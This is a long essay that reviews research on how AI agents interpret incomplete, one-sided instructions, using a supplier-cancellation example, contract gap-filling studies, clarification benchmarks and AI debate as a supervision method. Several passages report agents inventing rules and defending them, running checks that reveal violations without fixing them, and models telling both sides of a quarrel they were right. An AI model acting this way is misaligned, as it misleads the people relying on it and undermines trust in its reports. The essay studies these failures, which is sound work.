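In Social Security disability hearings in the United States, the claimant argues for benefits and usually nobody appears for the government to oppose the claim. In *Sims v. Apfel* (2000), Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for four of the nine Supreme Court justices on this point, described these proceedings as inquisitorial. The administrative law judge who hears the claim must investigate the facts and develop the arguments both for and against granting benefits.

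Ordinarily, someone who does not raise an issue with an agency may lose the right to raise it in court. In *Sims*, the Supreme Court held that a disability claimant had not lost that right by leaving some issues out of her request for review by the agency's Appeals Council. Thomas reasoned that requiring people to raise issues with the agency first makes most sense when opposing parties are responsible for developing them. Under *Sineneng-Smith*, the parties have that responsibility in ordinary litigation, but in a disability hearing the judge shares it.

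The administrative law judge is supposed to do nearly everything an opponent would do, including searching for contrary facts and questioning the claimant. *Sims* establishes this duty but does not measure how well judges carry it out. Fuller's argument and Dewatripont and Tirole's both give reason to doubt that one person can do this well, though the court's lawyers in Lind and colleagues' experiment did present their findings fairly.

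This arrangement is the closest of these to what an AI agent with search tools could do alone. For each supplier on which the two readings might differ, the AI would build separate cases for cancelling and for keeping the contract. It would look for evidence for each case and record where it had looked, so the firm could check whether it had searched as hard for Reading B as for Reading A. The firm would have to give it access to the operations department's files, or at least permission to ask someone there.

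If the firm gave its AI this duty, finding out about seasonal suppliers would be part of the AI's job. Under the reasoning in *Sims*, the manager's failure to mention them would then no longer excuse the AI for overlooking them.

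## How well do AI models infer intent from a one-sided record?

An AI would need few of these safeguards if it could infer what people meant from the record alone. The best evidence that models can do this comes from contracts. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman removed a term from real contracts and asked people and language models to work out what it had said from the rest of the document. Neither group had witnesses, a record of the negotiations or arguments from the parties. The models chose the right answer nearly nine times in ten, much more often than practising lawyers did.

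### Predicting a hidden term

Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman, two American law professors, wanted to test interpretation against a known correct answer, which researchers usually lack. Parties asked what they meant after a dispute has begun give self-serving answers, and surveys of strangers show only what strangers think. Hiding a term that the parties wrote avoids both problems, because the hidden term is the correct answer.

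One of their contracts was between a talent agency and a rapper about to tour Europe. Arbel and Hoffman invented a dispute in which the rapper cancels a show after a fall, and asked whether the agency could still claim its commission. Readers chose from four answers: no, because without a show there was no fee to take a commission from; no, because a medical emergency ends all payment duties; yes, in full; or yes, in part. The hidden clause gave the agency its full commission unless its own gross negligence had caused the cancellation. The questions for the other two contracts were whether a law firm earns its fee when a client settles without telling it, and whether a tea company must pay for bottles that its supplier made based on a forecast.

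The 465 members of the public were right 55 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Law students did slightly better, and 48 lawyers and judges reached 59 per cent. Six models averaged 88 per cent, ranging from 70 for GLM 5.1 to 100 for Claude Opus 4.6. The lawyers' lead over the public could have been due to chance, but the models' lead over every human group was large and statistically reliable.

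A reader can pick the right side without knowing the exact rule, so a follow-up question tested details, such as what would make the agency lose its commission. Someone guessing would get both questions right 6.25 per cent of the time. People answered both correctly about 26 per cent of the time, and the models did so 54 per cent of the time.

The bottle contract accounts for much of the models' shortfall. In 84 runs, a model correctly answered that the tea company had to pay, but it never chose the right price. In 81 of them, it chose the price printed in the contract's first section, although the hidden clause let the supplier charge current prices or the cost of materials plus storage. Arbel and Hoffman think this conspicuous number misled the models.

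### How much came from the contract?

A model may answer correctly by relying on the usual terms of such contracts rather than on the document itself. Arbel and Hoffman checked for this by asking the same questions with only the contract's title, and again with contracts rewritten to favour the other party.

| What the models read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Three contracts, complete except for the hidden term | 88% |
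| Only the titles of those contracts | 68% |
| The same contracts, rewritten to favour the other party | 60% |
| 119 further contracts, complete except for the hidden term | 87% |
| Those of the 119 whose hidden term matched the usual default | 93.6% |
| Those of the 119 whose hidden term departed from it | 59.8% |

With the full text, the models scored 63 percentage points above guessing. With only the title, they scored 43 points above guessing, so about two thirds of their gain over guessing did not depend on the text. Arbel and Hoffman give the same estimate. Removing the text did not measurably reduce accuracy for two of the three contracts (the law firm's and the one for bottles), but it reduced accuracy almost to chance for the artist's contract, apparently because the agency had made an unusual deal.

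Rewriting the contracts changed the models' predictions, which is evidence that the models use the text. But the predictions did not change enough, and Arbel and Hoffman call the models "excessively obstinate".

A yes-or-no test on 145 newly filed contracts had a similar result. The models could often name the winner from just a neutral description of the dispute. When a dispute was hard to guess that way, seeing the contract raised their accuracy from 26 to 49 per cent, which is still no better than chance. Arbel and Hoffman carried out this analysis after the fact and describe it as exploratory. They had also tried to identify the hard disputes in advance, using two weaker models, and found no reliable benefit. An agent could have similar trouble recognising which of its instructions are unusual.

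### When the bargain is unusual

Most of the 119 further contracts were too recent to be in the training data of GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6. The models did best on standard documents, such as promissory notes (98 per cent), and worst on terms that parties tend to negotiate individually, such as promises to cover each other's losses (61 per cent).

Arbel and Hoffman had a model classify each hidden term by whether it matched the usual legal or market default. They treat the classification as suggestive, since even experts might disagree about it. The two figures in the table and the overall accuracy of 87 per cent together imply that only about 22 of the 119 terms were unusual, so the overall figure mostly reflects conventional terms. Arbel and Hoffman point out that the model's 60 per cent accuracy on unusual terms is still higher than that of every group of people they tested, but those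 people had read only the original three contracts, so the comparison is loose.

The models also tended to be wrong on the same contracts. Of the 119 contracts, all six models were right on 87 and wrong on five, each of which appeared to reverse a usual rule. One of the five let a licensee pass its rights on to anyone without asking the licensor. If each model had erred independently 13 per cent of the time, the chance of all six missing even one contract would be less than one in a thousand. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.54, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means both models fail on exactly the same contracts.

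Agreement among models is still informative. All six gave the same answer on 89 contracts, and that answer was right on 87. The two exceptions, which were among the five contracts that every model missed, both involved an unusual term. Arbel and Hoffman conclude that consulting several models makes a reading easier to replicate and contest but does not independently verify it.

In the supplier case, a firm that has placed no order for 90 days has often finished with the supplier. Several models might therefore all choose Reading A, but their agreement would mostly reflect what firms usually do. The models would be most likely to make the same mistake on exceptions such as the seasonal supplier.

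### The critics and the reply

Critics had already challenged Arbel and Hoffman's earlier proposal that courts use language models to interpret contracts. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) argue in *Generative Misinterpretation* that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers. When he announced a draft of the article, Grimmelmann (2025) said it combined two critiques: experiments with models as interpreters give brittle and arbitrary results, and the usual justifications for using models don't work for judging. Hoffman admits in *Contract MadLibs* that one of the article's objections, that "there is no accessible source of ground truth for legal meaning", at first stumped him and Arbel.

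The masking study is a good answer to the objection about ground truth, at least for terms the parties wrote down, but not to the objection about judging. A judge has to give the losing party reasons, and an accurate prediction is not a reason. Arbel and Hoffman partly agree, since they would treat a model's prediction as one more piece of evidence and do not want models to replace judges or draft their decisions.

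Others object that rewording a question changes a model's answer. In *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025) warn that models' judgements about language are "highly sensitive to subtle prompting variations" and that users can easily steer the answers towards their own preconceptions. In *Not ready for the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) found only a weak to moderate correlation between models' interpretations and people's, with large differences between models and between versions of the question. The legal scholar Jonathan Choi reached a similar conclusion in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*.

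Choi put five contested legal questions to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, each in 2,000 different wordings. Arbel and Hoffman reanalysed the results and calculated that the verdict changed in at most 3 per cent of wordings for two questions, 2 to 9 per cent for another, and between 28 and 52 per cent for the remaining two. They also note that people disagree about as much as models do. When Choi asked about the ordinary meaning of words, a typical person's answer was 21 to 23 points away from the average human answer, and the three models' answers were about 20 to 24 points away from it.

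The reply works well for questions where the wording hardly matters. But on the two questions where the verdict was unstable, whoever writes the prompt has considerable influence over the answer. Arbel and Hoffman propose that each side in a contract dispute disclose its model, prompt and settings so that the other can run a competing query. They compare a model that a judge consults privately to an expert report that neither party can cross-examine, and they want the judge to tell the parties before consulting a model. So even these defenders of reading intent from the text would keep a role for the opposing party. The manager's AI has only her wording, and there is no opposing party to propose a different one.

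### From contracts to instructions

A negotiated contract gives a judge some evidence of both parties' interests, even if the judge sees nothing else. A seller who accepts a low price may insist on strict terms about returns, so a reader who sees the price can guess something about the returns clause. Arbel and Hoffman attribute part of the models' success to connections like this. In the artist's contract, for example, a visible section provided that cancellation would not affect the agency's right to commission.

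The purchasing manager wrote her twelve-word instruction alone. The operations department had no chance to insist on an exception for suppliers it needs in spring, so no other part of the instruction reflects one. Arbel and Hoffman suggest that courts may face a related problem if AI agents start drafting contracts, since they may have to look for intent in the instructions people gave those agents. Arbel and Hoffman don't claim to know how courts should do this.

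The law firm's fee agreement is a partial counterexample. The firm presumably drafted it with little input from the client, yet the models answered the main question about it as well without the text as with it. One side's wording can be easy to interpret if it follows a common form. An instruction to book a hotel room for a conference may be easy to interpret for this reason, unlike one that depends on what a particular firm buys in spring.

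Arbel and Hoffman also did part of an opponent's work by telling the readers what had happened, marking where the clause was missing, and listing four possible answers. The equivalent in the supplier case would be to ask whether the manager wants to cancel a supplier that the firm uses every spring, and to offer Reading B as one of the options. A model might well answer that correctly, but the manager's AI would have to think of the question first.

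The parties had also settled the hidden terms and written them down. Arbel and Hoffman think their results extend to terms the parties would readily have agreed on if they had thought of them, but not to points the parties disagreed on. The manager's case may belong in the first group, since she would probably spare the seasonal supplier if somebody mentioned it. But the AI would need to know about the spring orders to predict this.

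Some important facts do not appear in the contract. Bloomberg Tax's *ChatGPT Will Come for Partners’ Work in Contract Law, Says Prof* describes an early test in which Hoffman and Arbel asked GPT-4 to decide a case from the contract alone. GPT-4 gave one side a 10 per cent chance of winning. When they added the contents of a phone call from the trial evidence, the figure rose to 75 per cent. The first estimate did not indicate that such a call might exist. Arbel and Hoffman list *Frigaliment* among the deals that a model could get wrong by relying on the text, since the parties may not share the ordinary usage that the model has learned.

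### Do models allow for the side they have not heard?

A model could make up for some of this by being less confident when it has heard only one side, which Brenner's students largely failed to do. *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2026) tested how far such arguments move a model's answers. It used 30 controversial questions about history, politics and religion, each with three to seven one-sentence arguments for answering "yes". Five openly available models answered every question 50 times without the arguments and 50 times with them, and the most common answer counted as the model's opinion. The table gives the share of questions on which that opinion was "yes".

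| Model | "Yes" without the arguments | "Yes" after reading them in a paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 13% | 60% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 40% |
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23% | 43% |

The format of the arguments also mattered. In another version, the prompt showed each model a conversation in which it had supposedly accepted the arguments one by one, then asked whether it agreed with the overall conclusion. For these agree-or-disagree questions, the conversation was generally more persuasive than a paragraph. An agent that has agreed with several of the manager's remarks may be in a similar position when it interprets her instruction.

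Cisneros-Velarde replaced the arguments with ones written for a different question, and these had less effect. The models were therefore responding to what the arguments said, not just going along with whoever supplied them.

A model can reasonably change its opinion after reading a good argument, but it shouldn't move as far as it would if the other side had no reply. This experiment can't show whether the models moved too far, because none of them read both sides. The questions also had no agreed answers, and most opinions did not switch to the side the arguments favoured. The results show that one-sided arguments can move models a long way, but not that models ignore the missing side the way people tend to.

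ELEPHANT, a benchmark that Myra Cheng and colleagues published in 2025, comes closer to testing this. They gave 11 models separate accounts of the same moral conflict, one with each party as the user. In 48 per cent of cases, the models told both the person at fault and the person wronged that they were not in the wrong. A model that properly allowed for the other party's account would contradict itself much less often.

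Judging blame in a personal quarrel differs from interpreting an instruction, and a model may be reluctant to tell users that they behaved badly. But a firm could try the same check on its own agent by giving it the same ledger and instruction twice, once with the purchasing manager's explanation of why the firm is cutting suppliers and once with an explanation from the head of operations. If the agent interpreted "no longer use" differently depending on the speaker, the firm would know that it was relying heavily on whoever had spoken to it.

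### When the evidence is there and the agent misses it

In the tests so far, the models only had to answer questions about material they were given. An agent also has to find the relevant evidence among its files and act on it. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) tested this with instructions that left out most of what a task required.

In Liu and colleagues' main example, a shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the owner asks an agent to add automatic payment retries. The request logs show that a payment that timed out has usually gone through, with only the confirmation lost, so retrying it would usually charge the customer twice. The owner asked only for retries, but the true requirements include charging each order exactly once. Liu and colleagues call an agent "outcome aligned" if its work meets the true requirements even though the instruction is incomplete.

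They first examined 100 real exchanges between users and coding agents. In 56 per cent, the opening instruction left out something that later proved necessary. Users then added useful requirements, 52 per cent of which the agent could have inferred from the project and the work so far. By this count, only the user could have supplied the rest.

Their benchmark, TiGanEval, concentrates on the half an agent can infer. It has 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks, each with five true requirements. The opening instruction covers none of the five in 39 per cent of tasks, one in 50 per cent and two in the rest. The simulated user who gives it doesn't know the other requirements and may be wrong about the cause of the problem. The agent can discover all of these requirements from the files, the records or experiments it is free to run.

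An agent succeeds at a task only if its finished work meets all five requirements, with no partial credit for meeting some of them. The table shows how often five of the models succeeded.

| Model | Full instruction | Partial instruction, followed literally | Partial instruction, treated as evidence | Partial instruction, treated as evidence, after up to four submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 64% | 3% | 11% | 30% |
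| Kimi-K3 | 75% | 3% | 22% | 59% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 78% | 9% | 11% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81% | 19% | 25% | 61% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 81% | 11% | 28% | 63% |

(All columns except the last show success on the first submission.)

The models could usually do the work when they had the full list of requirements. With the partial instruction, the success rates of the eight strongest models fell by 53 to 67 percentage points, even when they were prompted to treat the instruction as evidence and investigate the project. The all-or-nothing measure makes the drop look steeper, but the share of requirements met also fell sharply, from 89 to 49 per cent for GPT-5.6-Sol. Writing a plan before starting work did not raise the success rate of any of the three models that tried it. The agents often stopped exploring too early and then carried out an incomplete plan.

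These scores are much lower than the 88 per cent in the contract study, but the tests are very different. Arbel and Hoffman's models had to choose one missing term from four options, while the agents in TiGanEval had to notice that something was missing, work out what it was and build it, up to five times per task. The tasks are also artificial, since Liu and colleagues used an AI system to design the users' misunderstandings and had people check the results. The drop is therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary instructions go wrong, but good evidence that an agent can have access to the necessary facts and still not use them.

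Liu and colleagues reviewed 100 failed attempts by twelve models and found that the agent had mishandled evidence in 72. In 25 of these, the agent made up a rule in place of one the project documented, and kept defending it. In 21, it ran a check that showed the violation but never fixed it. In 11, it repaired the specific fault the user had reported but not the rule behind it. The agent followed the user's mistaken belief despite records that contradicted it in only 10 cases, and in the other 5 it never ran the test that would have settled the question.

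The agent therefore erred more by sticking to a rule of its own than by trusting the principal too much. This looks a lot like the premature judgement that Fuller feared. An AI would make the same mistake if it settled on 90 days as the meaning of "no longer use", a figure the manager never mentioned. An opponent could help by pointing to the record that the agent had read and passed over.

In TiGanEval, the simulated user's complaints partly played this role. After each failed submission, the user described one practical consequence, such as a customer being charged twice. The strongest models fixed 37 to 59 per cent of the reported problems by their next submission, but at most 18 per cent of the problems that remained unreported. Most of the improvement after the first submission thus came from hearing a complaint. These complaints arrive only after the agent has delivered its work, which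 would be too late if the agent had already cancelled a supplier's contract.

The agents also did worse on the research tasks than on the software tasks. A missing software requirement often causes a visible fault when the agent runs the program. The research requirements concerned matters like controls and budgets, which cause no error when ignored, so the agent had to notice them in the records. Cancelling a supplier is more like the research tasks, because the cancellation goes through without an error message whether or not the firm needs the supplier.

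The AI might therefore overlook the seasonal supplier even if the ledger showed an order every spring. If the ledger covered only the past few months, even a better reading of it wouldn't reveal that pattern.

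## Can the AI find the missing evidence by asking and looking?

An AI whose ledger is too short to show the spring orders can still ask the purchasing manager, check other records it is allowed to open, or ask the other people a cancellation would affect. It would then be working like the judge in a disability hearing, who has to develop the case for both outcomes. Researchers have mostly studied questions to the person who gave the instruction. Those questions help a good deal, but in most of the tests that person already knows the answer, whereas the purchasing manager may not.

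### What the manager meant and what she knows

Suppose the AI asks her, "Do you mean every supplier without an order in 90 days?" She knows what she meant, so she can settle this. If she replies that she wants to drop only the suppliers the firm won't need again, Reading B is correct, though the AI still has to find out which suppliers those are.

The question "Does anyone plan to order from these suppliers again?" is about the firm's plans, and she isn't an authority on those just because she gave the instruction. She has never heard of the spring reorder plan, so her honest answer is "Not as far as I know". If the AI treats that as a no, its evidence will still be one-sided, even though the question was sensible.

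The value of her answer depends on whether she would have heard of a plan if there were one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that some department plans to reorder from one in ten of the suppliers on the AI's list. The manager would know of such a plan 25 per cent of the time, and she never reports a plan that doesn't exist. She says no when there is a plan she hasn't heard of (0.1 × 0.75, or 7.5 per cent of the time) and when there is no plan (90 per cent of the time). Her no therefore lowers the chance of a plan from 10 per cent to 7.7 per cent (7.5 divided by 97.5). The same arithmetic works for a search that finds nothing.

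| What the AI consults | Chance that it would reveal an existing plan | Chance of a plan after a "no" or an empty search |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 10% |
| The ledger and the manager's mail | 5% | 9.5% |
| The manager | 25% | 7.7% |
| The head of operations | 95% | 0.6% |

An agent therefore needs different sources to resolve uncertainty about intent and uncertainty about facts. Research on when agents should ask has focused mostly on intent. For example, *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* proposes training agents with rewards for questions that help identify the user's goal. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) comes closer to separating the two. Its prompt has the agent score its uncertainty about the request from 0 to 1, separately from its confidence in its next action. A score of 0 means that the goal specifies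 everything, and 0.5 means that the user probably has a preference they didn't state. The agent must ask if the score is above a set threshold.

That rule could well make the AI ask what "no longer use" means. But once the manager had confirmed a 90-day rule, the request would be clear and the score would drop, even though the AI still wouldn't know about the reorder plan. The AI's confidence in its action should reflect the chance that such a plan exists, but if the AI hasn't thought of one, it has no particular reason to be less confident.

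### How to use each source

The AI only needs to ask the manager about suppliers on which the two readings might differ. *CONTRA* (2026) describes a similar approach for coding agents, in which the agent first looks broadly for possible questions and then filters out unnecessary ones. When agents built on four different models were limited to five questions, this approach beat three other methods at asking the necessary questions without adding needless ones.

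The wording of the question also matters. The 90-day question is leading, since a busy manager sees a precise rule that sounds reasonable and says yes. She would learn more from a question that stated a consequence, such as "This would also end the contract with a supplier we used last April. Do you want that?" The AI can ask this only if it has found last April's order, so it makes sense to search before asking.

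To search well, the AI needs to work out what evidence for each reading would look like and where it would be. Evidence for Reading A is in the ledger. Evidence for Reading B might be in older orders, purchasing forecasts or letters from suppliers. There is some evidence that this kind of background helps. *CodeScout* (2026) found that adding context to descriptions of software problems raised the share that agents solved, across three models and three agent frameworks. The gains were largest for models that were weaker agents.

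An agent fixing software can often find what it needs in the project's files, but the manager's files contain mostly what the manager knows, so even a thorough search of them can return a lot of material from one side. That is why a search that finds nothing from the other side barely changes the figure in the table above.

The head of operations is the best source on future orders, but the manager may want to keep the cuts quiet, so the AI should have her permission before it raises the cancellations with anyone, particularly outside the firm. It can often ask about future orders without mentioning the cancellations, for example, "Which suppliers do you expect to use in the next twelve months?" The head of operations may also answer this more honestly, because if he knew that naming a supplier would save its contract, he might claim to need suppliers he will never use.

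### Do agents notice what is missing?

*Ambig-SWE* (2025) divides the task into three steps: detecting that an instruction is incomplete, asking a targeted question and using the answer. An agent can do one of these well and still fail at another.

*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) focuses on whether coding agents detect unclear instructions and ask about them. The researchers took 750 programming problems and had GPT-4o write three vaguer versions of each. One left out the goal, another left out technical requirements, and another replaced a precise term with a vague one. Three senior software engineers reviewed the rewritten problems. Eleven coding agents received these instructions, both in a test that allowed only one reply and in a scripted conversation. The table shows how well six of them found the missing requirements.

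| Agent | Missing requirements it asked about in a single reply | Missing requirements it recovered in conversation | Average turn in which it recovered them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT5-Coder | 66% | 95% | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63% | 93% | 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63% | 82% | 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 62% | 64% | 2.4 |
| Aider with GPT-5 | 59% | 40% | 1.6 |
| CodeLlama-70B | 54% | 39% | 1.6 |

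The agents differed much less in a single reply than in conversation, where some recovered nearly everything and others less than half. Li and colleagues noticed that GPT5-Coder tended to put several questions into one message, while Qwen2.5-Coder asked about one detail at a time, identifying the next one it needed only after getting an answer.

All eleven agents had instructions that encouraged them to ask, so these results don't show whether they would have asked unprompted. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do so in 300 sessions of simulated office work. Each instruction lacked something, and the agent had a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 used it in 52 per cent of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked 43 per cent of the way through the work and Claude 50 per cent.

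Asking more questions did not bring more success. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 3 per cent of its sessions and Claude in 11 per cent. Gulati and colleagues suggest that the quality of the questions may matter more than their number, but they treat this as a hypothesis because the two models differ in many other ways. *CONTRA*, which used agents built on newer models such as GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5, still reports that methods that let the model decide whether to ask often miss necessary questions.

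### Do agents do better with the answers?

Li and colleagues also found that GPT-4o solved 89 per cent of problems when the researchers had cleared up the ambiguity and 9 per cent when it had to guess. It did worst, at 7 per cent, when a vague term had replaced a precise one, which is the manager's problem with "no longer use". But the reviewers had checked that nobody could solve the vague versions without making assumptions, so the low score is partly a result of the design. The 89 per cent is also an upper limit on what GPT-4o could achieve by asking, because the researchers supplied the missing information.

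A better test lets the agent ask its own questions and then scores the finished work. *Ask or Assume* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) did this with real software faults from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, after removing crucial details from the descriptions. It compared a pair of agents, one of which only watched for missing information, with a single agent that both asked questions and fixed the code. The blog post *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026) summarises the June revision of the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

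| Set-up | Faults fixed |
|---|---|
| Incomplete description, no questions allowed | 54.8% |
| Incomplete description, single agent that can ask | 61.2% |
| Incomplete description, separate agent to detect missing information | 69.4% |
| Complete description | 70.4% |

(A comment posted alongside *Ask or Assume* gives 70.8 per cent for the complete description.)

The single agent closed about 41 per cent of the gap between the incomplete and complete descriptions, and the pair closed about 94 per cent. The pair asked questions on only 69 per cent of the tasks, about three per task. On the tasks where it didn't ask, it fixed 77 per cent of the faults, about the same share as an agent that couldn't ask.

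The same set-up with another model, Kimi K2.6, also fixed 69.4 per cent, but it asked questions on 87 per cent of the tasks, averaging nearly nine questions. Users would find that much more annoying, and the result was no better. Constant interruptions may also teach people to approve questions without reading them, and their answers would then no longer be evidence of what they want.

Larger tasks give an agent more chances to get an answer and not use it. *ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had agents build 480 software projects in 12 programming languages. Each agent began with a vague request that averaged 276 tokens (word fragments), compared with 6,764 for the full requirements. It could ask up to 16 questions of a simulated user, a model that could reply only from a stored list of the hidden requirements.

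| Model | Hidden requirements recovered | Questions that matched nothing on the list | Tests the finished software passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70% | 22% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74% | 20% | 37.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 28% | 27.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 64% | 28% | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58% | 24% | 21.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44% | 29% | 0.8% |

Models that recovered more requirements usually built better software, but not always. GLM-5.1 recovered more than Gemini 3.1 Pro but passed slightly fewer tests. On a subset of 50 smaller projects, Peng and colleagues gave the agents every stored answer at the start, so they didn't have to ask. Four of the six models still did worse than when they were given the full requirements as one document.

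They then varied the number of questions for GLM-5.1 on the same subset. It passed 23 per cent of tests with 8 questions, 37 per cent with 16 and 34 per cent with 24, even though it recovered the most requirements with 24. Ready-to-run examples of correct behaviour helped far more. They let the model check its work as it went, and its pass rate rose from 37 to 62 per cent even though it recovered slightly fewer requirements.

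The manager's AI could do something similar with her answers. If she says "keep anything seasonal", the AI should check each cancellation against that, for example by comparing the list with all the orders from the past two years. Otherwise it may carry on with its 90-day list without applying her answer.

### When an answer comes too late

Gulati and colleagues measured how quickly an answer loses its value as the work proceeds. They took tasks from three benchmarks and used 84 versions that each lacked some information. They stopped the agents from asking questions and inserted the missing information as a message from the user at a chosen point in the work, so the results reflect timing and not skill at asking.

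They reasoned that an answer can help only with work the AI hasn't committed to. If C is the share of the AI's actions so far that depend on the missing information, an answer is worth at most (1 − C) times its initial value. If the AI has based half of its actions on the wrong reading, even a perfect answer is worth at most half its initial value.

The next table compares missing goals (what the user wants produced) with missing inputs (which data to use). The percentages show how often at least one of three attempts succeeded.

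| When the answer arrived | Goal, tool-use tasks | Input, tool-use tasks | Goal, coding tasks | Input, coding tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the original instruction | 80% | 57% | 83% | 83% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% | 86% | 100% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% | 81% | 92% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% | 67% | 79% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% | 81% | 79% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% | 71% | 75% |
| Never | 40% | 33% | 46% | 63% |

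On the tool-use tasks, an answer about the goal helped a lot at the start and very little by the halfway point. An answer about inputs helped less at the start, but its value fell more gradually, which Gulati and colleagues attribute to agents finding some inputs by exploring. This difference fits the supplier case, where the AI can look for facts in records but has to ask the manager what she intended.

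Gulati and colleagues conclude that an answer arriving after the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than if it had never asked. Their coding results contradict this, because agents that got the latest answers still did much better than agents that got none. Each figure in the table also rests on only 18 to 28 task-model pairs. In the office tasks, success was too rare to show a clear effect of timing.

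Coding agents may recover better because they can rewrite a file, but an AI can't take back a cancellation that a supplier has already accepted. It can keep reading the ledger without committing the firm to anything, but it should find out what the manager means before it sends the first letter.

### A user who always knows the answer

In most of these experiments, the researchers began with a complete task, removed part of it and gave that part to a simulated user. ClarEval's scripts match the agent's questions to prepared replies. ICAE-Bench's simulated user works from a list of the hidden requirements, and the one in Gulati and colleagues' office sessions returned the deleted text. In Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues' *SWE-INTERACT*, the simulated user starts with vague instructions and reveals the requirements over several turns.

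This makes scoring easy, because the researchers know the right answer. It also means the experiments measure how well agents recover something the user knew and left out. The results support asking the manager what she meant by "no longer use", but they show very little about what an agent would do if she honestly said she knew of no plans to reorder when such plans existed.

A simulated user is also harder to mislead than a real one. It has the correct answer whatever the agent suggests, whereas the manager may not make up her mind until she sees the question. GPT-5.2 tended to ask specific questions, such as whether to use first-quarter data for the 2025 fiscal year or the calendar year. Such a question is convenient if one of the options is right, but if neither is, a real user in a hurry might choose the closer one.

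Researchers could test the manager's situation by adding a simulated colleague, the head of operations, who has the reorder plan. The simulated manager would truthfully reply "Not as far as I know". Researchers could count how often the agent stopped at her reply, how often it went on to ask him, and how often it bothered him about suppliers that nobody needed. They would also have to include cases with no plan, because otherwise an agent could score well by asking everybody about everything.

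### An investigator who stops too soon

An AI can ask and search and still gather evidence for only one side. The ledger shows no order in 90 days, the manager says yes to the 90-day rule, and the AI concludes that two sources support Reading A. Both pieces of evidence are real, but the AI chose the search and the question with Reading A already in mind. Similarly, the coding agents that Liu and colleagues studied often stopped exploring too early.

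Before its first search, the AI could write down what evidence would support each reading and who would have it. It would then finish only when it had checked each item or recorded that it couldn't. For the seasonal supplier, the list would include operations' purchasing plans, and the manager could see that nobody had checked them. This wouldn't help if the AI had never thought of Reading B, because it writes the list itself.

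Edwards and Schuster's results suggest that it helps if the agent looking for gaps isn't also doing the work. According to the blog post, Claude Sonnet 4.5 working as a single agent asked 44 per cent of its questions late in the task, when it had probably already settled on an approach. With a separate agent watching for missing information, 85 per cent of the questions came in the early and middle stages. That agent had to spot what the description left out, which is easier than making the best case for a reading that the other agent has rejected.

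## Can a second AI model argue the other reading?

A firm could give that job to a simulated opponent, a second model assigned to argue against the reading that the acting AI favours. Here it would argue for Reading B, whatever the first model had concluded. The best evidence on whether this would work comes from research on debate, in which two AI models argue against each other before a human or model judge. Debate has helped human judges fairly consistently but model judges only sometimes. The clearest gains came when the debaters knew something that the judge didn't.

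### Taking an opponent apart

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The three assumed that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. To measure what the opponent adds, researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. They usually assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge can't do well just by agreeing.

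Debate differs from consultancy in several ways at once. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) separated these differences by adding two intermediate procedures. Each question was about a short story and had two possible answers. The debaters could read the story, but the judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, saw only the passages they quoted.

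| Procedure | What the judge reads | Judge accuracy | What the gain over the previous row reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | The case for one answer | 68% | – |
| Ensembled consultancy | The case for each answer, in separate sessions whose scores are averaged | 72% | Having a case for the rival answer at all |
| Double consultancy | Both cases together, with no rebuttal | 75% | Comparing the cases side by side |
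| Debate | Both cases, and each side's reply to the other | 77% | Rebuttal, and training against an opponent |

Seven of the nine points came from showing the judge the rival case. Rebuttal accounts for at most the other two, and perhaps neither, because the debaters had trained against an opponent and the consultants had trained alone, which could also explain the difference. The judge was just as accurate after one-turn debates, in which neither side could reply. If this holds for instructions, the AI may need only a short written case for each reading, rather than a long argument between two models.

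But the rival case in these experiments contained quotations that the judge could not otherwise see. The seven points therefore reflect both the second argument and the new facts.

### When the debaters hold the text

Earlier experiments with stories hidden from the judge suggest that the facts mattered a great deal. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had people argue before human judges, and recruited most of the participants from New York University's debate team. They also tried GPT-4 as the debater. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used models as debaters and both people and models as judges.

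| Experiment | Accuracy after consultancy | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues: human debaters, human judges | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues: GPT-4 debaters, human judges | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues: model debaters, human judges | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues: model debaters, model judges | 54% | 76% |

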